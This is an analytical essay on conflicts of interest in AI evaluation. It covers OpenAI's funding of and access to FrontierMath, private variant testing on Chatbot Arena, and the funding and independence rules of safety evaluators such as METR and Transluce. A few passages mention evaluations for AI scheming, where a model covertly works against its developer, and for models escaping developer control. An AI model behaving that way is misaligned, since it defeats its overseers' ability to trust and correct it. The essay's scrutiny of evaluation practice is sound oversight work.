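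That did not satisfy everyone. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, who wanted OpenAI to explain its business arrangements with Epoch AI and whether it had trained "directly or indirectly" on the material. He argued that OpenAI had designed its o3 presentation to make the company look closer to human-level AI than it was.

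### What the mathematicians had agreed to

The harm to contributors is the best documented, because Epoch AI admits the main facts. The mathematicians signed agreements to keep their problems secret, and most of them reportedly believed that only Epoch AI would use the problems. A mathematician might be glad to help the public track AI's progress but unwilling to help a developer speed it up, or might accept less pay from a non-profit than from OpenAI. Contributors who didn't know about OpenAI's funding could not refuse or ask for more pay because of it.

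AIChief's *AI benchmarking group faces criticism over OpenAI funding transparency* reports that OpenAI's exclusive access unsettled several contributors, citing Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford. Nobody seems to have surveyed all the contributors, so it is unclear how many would have refused to contribute had they known. They were wronged regardless of how many would have refused and whether OpenAI misused any problems.

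### What readers could know

For six weeks, readers of the paper could not learn that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. They had to wait about another month to learn that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. The second omission matters more for interpreting o3's score because the access, unlike the payment alone, gave OpenAI a possible advantage over its rivals. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says both facts were disclosed on the day of the o3 announcement, but Epoch AI says that it did not explain the access until later.

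There is little evidence on how much trust Epoch AI lost, since nobody measured it before and after. Mathematicians still remember the case. *First Proof* (2026), which introduces a separate test built from mathematicians' own research, mentions both OpenAI's funding and its access in describing FrontierMath. Yet companies still value the benchmark. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that Epoch AI regularly tests systems from all major providers on it.

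Keeping a test's problems secret protects it from cheating, but readers then have to rely on whoever holds the problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that a reader who can't see the problems doesn't know what a jump in score from 30% to 60% means. The new model may reason much better, or many of the problems may have turned out to be simpler than their authors thought. Readers who have to trust the benchmark maker on such questions have more reason to want to know who funds it.

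### Whether access raised the score

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, and it scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test. Some people took this as proof that the 25% had been false. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* suggests that the higher figure probably came from a version with more computing behind it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had said at the December launch that the score required "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computing on each answer. OpenAI's chart that day also had a second bar for o3, at about 7%, but the company did not explain the difference.

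The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reports OpenAI's statement that it had tuned the released model for speed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, and that the two companies tested on different sets of problems. OpenAI used 180 and Epoch AI used 290.

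The gap therefore shows that the 25% was a poor guide to what customers would get, not that OpenAI cheated. If anything, it is slight evidence against the simplest kind of cheating, memorising the answers. A model that had done so would need little computing to repeat them, and it should have done well on Epoch AI's test too, since OpenAI could see most of those solutions.

A held-out set allows a better test, because if access helped, OpenAI's models should do better on the problems the company could see than on the ones it couldn't. On Tier 4, they did worse on the problems the company could see. The table combines results from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and the GPT-5.4 post. The GPT-5 Pro row counts every problem the model solved in at least one of two runs.

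| OpenAI model | Solved, of 28 problems OpenAI could see | Solved, of 20 held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

On the easier tiers, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 52% of them compared with 42% of the held-out ones. Epoch AI found that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant.

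These results make a large advantage from access unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. All three models were tested on the same 48 Tier 4 problems, so the rows are not independent. Unless Epoch AI chose the held-out problems at random, they may be easier, which could hide a benefit from access. Comparing scores on the same two groups of problems for models from other developers, who could see neither group, would test this. If those models also did better on the held-out problems by a similar margin, access probably made little difference. This is close to Oostrom's method of comparing trials of the same drugs with different funders.

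The comparisons also come too late to settle the original dispute. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it tested the model on held-out problems. OpenAI released a different version of o3, and no held-out result has been published for the version that scored 25%.

Other developers have since scored well without access to the problems. For example, Epoch AI's staff entered the Tier 4 problems into Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician themselves and collected its answers. The system solved 23 of 48, a record at the time.

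Mistakes in the benchmark probably distorted the scores more than OpenAI's access did. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. All the scores above come from the uncorrected version. The errors could help detect cheating, because a model that gives the same wrong answer as the official solution may well have seen that solution.

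### The new disclosure rules

After the dispute, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors, before they took part, about industry funding and who would have access to the data. It also promised to disclose sponsorship and data access to the public without being asked. The December footnote had not covered data access.

For the original benchmark, Epoch AI has largely kept the public part of its promise. It states on its results pages that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and the GPT-5.4 post gives the exact numbers. Outsiders have a harder time checking what Epoch AI now tells contributors.

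A benchmark maker can disclose its tie to a developer on its own website, but many people will see only the score in the developer's announcement. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch post for that model, advertises a 98% score on Tier 4 without mentioning that OpenAI paid for the test. The post also quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch AI praising the model's mathematical work.

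The developer also controls the comparison with its rivals in its own post. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) found that the Tier 4 score OpenAI listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within hours of publication, then rose to 83%. A later version of the post gives 87.8% again. Astra's own score did not change. Tier 4 has only 41 private problems left, so the initial drop amounts to four answers. OpenAI said it had made corrections to give its best estimate of each model's performance.

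Epoch AI's next mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, consists of questions that no mathematician has solved, so there are no solutions for a funder to see. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which announced the pilot version, names the benchmark's funder, Schmidt Sciences, in the first line. Epoch AI owns the benchmark and sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions. It promised to offer access to everyone on the same terms. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, OpenAI was the only buyer when the full version launched in July 2026. OpenAI could therefore still practise on the test when its rivals could not, but only because they had not bought access.

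FrontierMath Erdős, launched in September 2026, removes even that advantage. It uses 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody knew the answers, so OpenAI could not have supplied them. Anyone can download the problems and the code. A model has to write a proof that a computer can check line by line. In the main test, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none.

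The disclosure was less complete this time. Neither *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) nor *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) names a funder. Adamczewski and Bloom say that they used a pre-release version of Astra and that all their attempts with it took more than $220,000 of computing. They don't say whether OpenAI supplied any of that computing free. If OpenAI did, that would be in-kind support from the developer whose model came first. If Epoch AI paid, a sentence saying so would have removed the doubt, as one did for the IBIB benchmark.

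### Who pays Epoch AI now

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. The largest by far was $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, in October 2026. Coefficient Giving had also given $600,000 for computing in July, which may have paid for the Erdős tests. This much charitable money should make it easier for Epoch AI to refuse a contract with a confidentiality clause than it was in 2024.

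Epoch AI still works for the companies whose models it tests. In 2026 its projects with OpenAI included an audit of FrontierMath's data as well as the sale of the verifiers, and it worked with Google DeepMind to evaluate the AI co-mathematician. Earlier clients include xAI and Anthropic. The page that lists this work gives no amounts and may leave out projects worth less than $30,000, so readers can't tell how much Epoch AI depends on any one developer. Epoch AI says that most of its money comes from grants and donations, and that when choosing partners it considers whether it will have full editorial independence.

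Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It argues that these investments would give it more money when its work matters most. The shares also give it a financial interest in the industry's success, which would remain even if it stopped working for developers.

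## Chatbot Arena and private testing before publication

On Chatbot Arena, a website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, visitors vote on which AI model gave the better reply. There is no answer key, unlike on FrontierMath, where mathematicians can check a model's answers. Developers can't control the votes, but they can enter several versions of a model privately and see how each one does before choosing which to release.

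### How votes become a rating

A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before that point count towards the rankings.

The site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a strength, because counting wins would be unfair to models that faced stronger opponents. The chance that model A beats model B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so if A's strength is 3 and B's is 1, A should win 75% of the time. The site finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, which lets it compare two models that were never paired but faced some of the same opponents.

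It then converts the strengths to a scale like the one for chess ratings. A model that leads another by 20 points should win about 53% of their contests, and one that leads by 100 points should win about 64%. Most users would hardly notice a 20-point difference, but *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) shows that people publicly discuss leads of 5 to 20 points.

### Twenty-seven versions before Llama 4

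*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Chatbot Arena records covering 2 million contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. The researchers also collected about 5,800 contests in early 2025 and found many unreleased models competing under code names. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the site's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 variants on the main site, while university laboratories tested none. The site published scores only for models that developers later released.

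Several members of the team worked for Cohere, a developer whose models the site ranks. They disclose this and say they began investigating because the site seemed to show Cohere's model to voters less often than rivals' models.

The operators, who then called themselves LMArena, denied favouring large companies. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they pointed out that they had published their rules for unreleased models in March 2024. Any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and Cohere had tested nine in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. But developers had to know about this option to use it. LMArena also promised to state explicitly in future that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the old rules had not made this clear.

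LMArena also stressed that it published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, objected that this did not address the main problem, which was that a company could still wait for the scores and then release whichever variant scored highest.

### The best of 27 equal models

Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good variants, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each variant has a 2.3% chance of being rated more than 20 points too high. The chance that this happens to at least one of the 27 is 1 − 0.977^27, or almost half. On average, the highest-rated variant will look 20 points better than it is.

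The average excess equals the standard deviation times the expected highest value among that many random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 draws, that value is almost exactly 2.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best, if the error is 10 points | If the error is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

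The error shrinks with more votes. For a model that wins about half its contests against opponents with well-established ratings, the standard error is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. A 10-point error is therefore realistic for a short private test.

LMArena estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, which matches the last column of the table. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, although a summary box in the same paper still gives about 100 points for 10. LMArena objected that they had picked the spread of scores arbitrarily, which is a strong objection because the spread determines the estimated gain. The simulated variants also differed in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the best one was real improvement rather than luck.

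Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to the live site. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who could keep only the higher rating would have gained four places from that noise.

### Luck and voters' tastes

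Variants usually differ in quality, so suppose their true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring of 27 variants will then appear about 28 points better than the average one, and on average half of that lead will be real. If new visitors vote on that variant, their votes alone should show a lead of about 14 points.

LMArena argued on similar grounds that the boost from luck shrinks as new votes arrive, and that it is good for developers to find their best model. How fast the boost shrinks depends on whether the rating still counts the votes from the private test. If the winner has 3,000 of those votes and receives 3,000 new ones, a rating based on all 6,000 will still contain about half of that boost, while a rating based only on the new votes will contain none of it on average.

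New votes can't remove an advantage that comes from tuning a model to voters' tastes, because the voters prefer its answers. Llama 4 is the best-known case. A statement from Chatbot Arena, which Willison reproduced in April 2025, described Meta's entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. The site then added the version that anyone could download. Finding out whether the customised version was better at anything besides pleasing voters would have required a different kind of test.

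Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, with data from the site making up none, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site's visitors, with GPT-4o as the judge. Against a rival model from Meta, the copy trained without the site's data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the 70% copy won 49.9%. But on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, the 70% copy scored slightly lower than the copy trained without the site's data, 65.9% compared with 66.5%.

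LMArena objected that no people had voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings closely match those on the live site, but a model trained on the site's data might still improve less with human voters. The experiment is stronger evidence that a model can get better at the kind of questions asked on the site without improving in general. Arena now adjusts its ratings for the style of answers, which may remove some of the advantage of a pleasing format.

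### Who receives the visitors' questions

Developers can learn voters' tastes from the questions that voters send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of contests, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka. The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired.

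A developer can use old questions to prepare for new ones because visitors repeat questions. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

LMArena disputed that open models' share of the data was 8.8% and put it at 40.9%. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as open. Singh and colleagues' figure of about 9% covers only models whose makers publish more than the finished weights. With open-weight models included, their total is 38.6%, close to LMArena's. LMArena also said it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them. This is a sensible way to run a website, but it gives the most data to developers who are already ahead.

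### From research project to company

The project became a company in April 2025, according to Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies. A month later, LMArena announced $100 million in funding and promised to remain "a neutral, open, community-driven space". It has since shortened its name to Arena.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, led that first round with UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money. In January 2026, UC Investments and the venture firm Felicis led a second round of $150 million. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led a third round in October that valued Arena at $3.1 billion. The investment arms of Salesforce and Dell also took part. Venture firms often invest in several AI companies, so an investor in Arena may also own part of a developer that Arena ranks.

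Arena began selling evaluations in September 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 it was earning money from AI developers and other businesses at a rate of $100 million a year. Customers pay for what they use, so Arena has to keep winning their business. Arena has run more than 300 tests of unreleased models. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* points out that the companies paying for private tests also compete on the public leaderboard.

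Like credit-rating agencies, Arena depends on the companies it judges. An agency's own staff decide its ratings, but Arena's visitors vote without knowing which model is which, so a developer can't buy their votes by paying Arena. However, Arena decides how often visitors see each model, when to retire it, and how many variants a developer can test. There is no public evidence that payments have influenced these decisions. Arena publishes its rating code and some of the votes, so outsiders can check the calculations, but they can't check the private scores that developers chose not to publish.

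### Arena's rules now

Singh and colleagues recommended five changes. The table compares them with Arena's rules as of October 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Only the developer sees private results, and it can withdraw a model during the test |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers can test several, as far as the site has capacity |
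| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such requirement |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena now marks a model's rating as preliminary if it tested the model privately before release, and keeps the mark until the model has "enough fresh votes". In December 2025, LMArena applied such a mark only to models from developers that had tested more than 10 variants at once, and removed it after 2,000 new votes. The newer rule covers more models, but readers can't tell how many votes are enough. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that the rule no longer specified a number of votes by April 2026.

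The rules also don't require Arena to publish how many variants a developer tested. With that number and the margin of error, a reader could estimate how much of a new rating might be due to luck.

Another rule addresses part of the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it turns out to be different. A developer can still tune a model to voters' tastes and then release it.

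### A simulated market with a paid evaluator

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to explore what might happen when an evaluator sells services to the developers it ranks. The simulated market has six developers, one evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. Depending on the run, either language models or fixed rules make the decisions for the developers, regulator and funders.

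When the evaluator becomes a business, developers can spend research money on extra submissions, and the best one counts. In the runs with language models, each developer could make up to 10 submissions per round. Paying customers also get early access to new benchmarks, which moves their estimate of what each benchmark rewards 70% of the way to the true value. Some developers get extra money for submissions from a rich parent company.

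The main outcome was the gap between a model's published score and how well it met customers' needs. Selling services widened this gap by 0.011 in one run with language models and by 0.008 in the other. These changes are small compared with developers' starting abilities, which were mostly between 0.25 and 0.55. The leading developers' hold on the market weakened slightly in those two runs. It tended to strengthen in 30 runs with fixed rules, although chance could explain the strengthening.

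Dave and colleagues acknowledge that two runs can suggest the direction of an effect but cannot reliably measure its size. They also set the early-access advantage high enough to stand out from the random variation between runs, and removed the usual delay in reporting scores to make the effect as likely as possible to appear. Published scores in the simulation can never fall, so a lucky score lasts, whereas on Arena new votes would pull it down. Their formula for how much luck inflates the best score among many variants is also approximate. For 27 variants and an error of 10 points, it gives an excess of 26 points instead of 20.

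The simulation's results suggest that selling extra attempts and early access could make scores less informative even if the evaluator is honest. The simulation does not cover evaluators who soften their judgments to keep customers, which is what critics of paid evaluators usually fear.

### Companies that sell training data and rank models

Some companies rank AI models and also sell developers the data to train them. Scale AI sells training data and has run its SEAL leaderboards since 2024. Bansal and Maini found that the company listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models. Two other data sellers, Surge AI and Mercor, use public benchmarks to help sell their products, according to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*.

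These companies have advantages as evaluators. They can pay experts to write difficult questions and keep the questions out of training data. But if the same experts write training examples and later grade the models, they may prefer answers in the style they taught.

Bansal and Maini tested this with two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of the experts at two rival companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the same small model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies' replies to 805 new questions. Claude chose the copy trained on its own answers 60.9% of the time, while GPT-4o chose that copy 49.3% of the time. On a scale like Arena's, the Claude-trained copy was 81 points ahead by Claude's judgments and 7 points behind by GPT-4o's.

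The experiment can't show which judge was more accurate, and human experts may favour their own style less than language models do. Bansal and Maini saw no sign of this bias in the SEAL rankings at the time. They recommend that evaluators declare their financial ties to developers, and that different organisations handle training and evaluation.

Arena has a similar conflict, because it shares visitors' conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models. Assigning different staff to evaluate models and to help developers would not solve it, since the same visitors write the questions and cast the votes.

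## Who funds the outside evaluators of AI safety

Arena can sell private tests because every developer wants to know whether people will like its next model. A report on whether that model might escape its developer's control has few buyers besides the developer. Some of the best-known safety evaluators therefore rely on donations, public money and free use of the models they test. Evaluators that refuse developers' money can still have indirect ties to them, because some donors work for AI developers or have invested in them.

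### Who runs the tests in system cards

When developers release a new model, they often publish a system card, a document that reports the model's tests and risks. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it, and then to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 run by outsiders, or roughly two per card.

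The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some developers help fund evaluators of their own models. Most of the rest of the money comes from a few charities, companies and governments. The funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce, though in a small field some evaluators would share funders even if each had found its donors separately.

The map covers only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. The count gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a long investigation, and it leaves out reports that evaluators publish themselves, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The 68% therefore measures what developers cite, and it may understate how much outsiders examine the models.

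An evaluator with one dominant donor is in a weak position even if the donor never asks for anything. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI at least $34.6 million between March 2025 and October 2026, about two-thirds of it in a single grant. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* uses Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory that works on AI safety methods, to show what can happen when such grants stop. Redwood reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, and kept going by spending its savings. Its tax filing doesn't explain the drop in revenue. Tech Policy Press argues for pooled funding partly because it considers philanthropy too unpredictable and too small for this work.

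### Where METR and Transluce draw the line

METR, which ran the trial of coding tools, gets most of its funding from donations. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. According to its *Why donate?*, it also refuses donations made by employees of the leading developers or at their direction.

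METR used to be less strict. In an undated forum post, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding.

METR accepts free tokens, the small units of text that AI developers use to price access to their models. The newsletter writer SE Gyges objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that tokens are these companies' main product, and that an evaluator who takes millions of dollars' worth of them is not independent. METR calls the free tokens "significant".

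The objection is fair for only some of the free tokens. METR has to run a model to test it, and if it paid full price, its donors' money would go to the company it is examining. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, and it would otherwise have to buy those tokens. METR could accept free tokens for testing a developer's models and buy the rest.

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The companies themselves gave it nothing. All the gifts were unrestricted, meaning the donors did not tie the money to particular projects.

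| | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Money from AI developers | Has accepted none | Allows it, but received none in 2025 |
| Donations from developers' employees | Refuses them | 38% of revenue in 2025 |
| Evaluations paid for by developers | None | Allows them, but had done none by November 2026 |
| Free model use | Accepts it | Allows it, and discloses it in the research that used it |
| Staff with conflicts of interest | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | At a minimum, removes anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it |

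Nearly a third of Transluce's income comes from donations by Anthropic employees. Many of these donors presumably own Anthropic shares, so a damaging report on the company could cost them money. But an employee who donates to an outside evaluator may want tougher oversight than Anthropic does.

The 38% is also a minimum, because Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if they worked there when they donated. Someone who left Anthropic in May with a large shareholding and donated in June would not be counted. Transluce's disclosure is still unusually useful, because it shows how much Transluce depends on each company's staff, which a plain list of donors wouldn't show.

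Apollo Research tests mainly for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. It also offers a product called Watcher. Sales could free an evaluator from relying on donors, but some of that money might come from the developers it tests. Apollo has reason to want more money. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators who work inside developers may not achieve much if they have too few resources.

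The British government's AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so it does not depend on donors or customers. It can still face pressure from ministers, and a government may want both strict safety tests and investment from AI companies. The institute also helps fund METR, so when the two agree about a model, their judgments are not fully independent.

### A standard that evaluators wrote for themselves

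In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that now has twelve members, published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page, and METR (2025) reported that its staff had contributed to the standard. Evaluators therefore helped write the standard for their own work, which is a reason to read its wording closely, although professions often write their own rules and few outsiders know this work well enough to do it for them.

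These are the main clauses on control, money and staff.

| Clause | What AEF-1 asks for |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | The developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator |
| 2.3 | The evaluator publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and follows it |
| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation |
| 2.4(3) | The disclosure includes any equity stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator |
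| 2.4(5) | The evaluator states whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor |

Clause 2.2 comes closest to a firewall rule, while the clauses under 2.4 are disclosure rules.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the AEF-1 standard ignores decades of experience with conflicts of interest in medicine and so leaves gaps that other fields closed long ago. Nearly all of the standard's 39 references are about AI, and around a third are to its authors' own work. It runs to about 19 pages, which is not a fault in itself, while medical journal editors use a policy of about one page.

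### Old jobs and new ones

The question in clause 2.4(5) is whether staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a competitor. Someone who left the developer last month or will start there next month can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks but, as Bak-Coleman points out, answered "No" to the checklist question on simultaneous employment. Both statements were accurate because the question did not cover job talks.

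Bak-Coleman is right about the question's wording. But clause 2.4 also contains a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, which is broad enough to cover job talks. METR did disclose the talks, though not in the checklist, so a reader who looks only there will miss them.

Bak-Coleman's other examples concern evaluators' past work for OpenAI. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and was credited in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among other companies. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. Bak-Coleman shows that these ties existed and that the checklist question doesn't cover them, but not that they affected the reports' conclusions.

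Evaluators can't easily avoid hiring former employees of AI developers. Barnes explains that METR has to judge increasingly complicated arguments about how developers train their models, so it needs researchers who might otherwise work for those companies, and it competes with their rapidly rising pay. A ban on former employees would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems. A four-year disclosure rule would keep them eligible and add a few lines to each report.

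When an evaluator is discussing a job with the developer they are evaluating, disclosure isn't enough, because readers can't tell how much the hope of a job softened the report. The evaluator's employer can usually assign someone else, although this is harder for METR, which has told the press it has about 35 staff, according to Gyges. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods before people move from a developer to its auditor or vice versa.

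METR's conflict policy has a good test for cases like this. Staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether an outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. I think many outsiders would trust it materially less if someone who played a large part in judging a company was discussing a job there at the same time.

### Rivals, relatives and friends

Clause 2.2 rules out control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. As worded, it would allow Anthropic to control an evaluator that tests OpenAI. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the policy of two American heart associations, whose guideline panels count ties to the maker of a competing drug as relevant. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on recommendations affected by the tie.

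The closest real case is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in the company in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named it as one of its embedded assessors, evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and an investment can be far too small to give control. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it.

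A competitor's stake in an evaluator also differs from the problems in earlier cases, because it would tend to make the evaluator too harsh rather than too kind. OpenAI chose Goodfire, so it was apparently not worried about this, but readers comparing the two companies' safety still have a reason to want to know about the stake.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, is stricter on this point than the Forum's earlier rules. It asks that no frontier AI company own or govern an embedded evaluator, even one that is evaluating a different company. It also asks that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with these companies and receive no payment that depends on their findings. The letter covers only embedded evaluators, however, and is not binding. Transluce already discloses funding from a developer's immediate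 competitors and their employees when it publishes findings.

Conflicts of interest involving friends and relatives are harder to deal with. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who co-founded an AI company, gave his shares to his sister and now tests the company, which she still runs. No specific question in the checklist would cover this. Transluce's policy covers shares held by spouses and dependants, so it would also miss the sister's shares.

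In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that accountants in the same position would probably have to withdraw, since an auditor who had lived with or dated a client would normally count as having a conflict of interest. That standard is reasonable for close relationships, but applying it to every acquaintance in a field this small would leave almost nobody to do the work.

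### The next invitation

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot address evaluators' fear of losing future access. This is true, and I doubt any checklist could, since a developer never has to state the threat. Gyges makes the same point about METR, whose staff will know that Anthropic can end the arrangement.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial condition. Operational independence is harder, because evaluators cannot study a company's private systems without its cooperation.

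METR's publications are the best evidence that it still criticizes AI developers publicly. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

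Anthropic kept working with METR, and in October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. The next month, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also criticised Anthropic's wording. In August, the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic could easily have accepted the original wording, since 1.97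 is less than two.

These findings make it hard to claim that METR cannot criticise Anthropic. But METR might have criticised Anthropic more if Anthropic had no power over its access, and there is no report written under those conditions to compare. Anthropic had also publicly promised to accept outside evaluators, so removing the most prominent one after a bad review would have been embarrassing. A developer that had promised less might be more willing to remove a critical evaluator.

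The ties matter more when readers can't check the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its November assessment, though METR could share its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing. Readers who distrust a FrontierMath score can wait for someone to test the model again, but they have much less evidence for checking METR's judgment of a private report.

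### Donors who own part of a developer

An evaluator funded by a developer's shareholder has a different kind of tie to the developer than one the developer pays directly. The shareholder loses money if a report harms the company, even if the company has no part in the donation and the shareholder never discusses the report with the evaluator. Suppose an investor owns $1 billion of a developer's shares and gives an evaluator $5 million a year. If a damning report cut the share price by 1%, the investor would lose $10 million, twice the annual gift.

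In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund the evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, the charities had a name like "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures".

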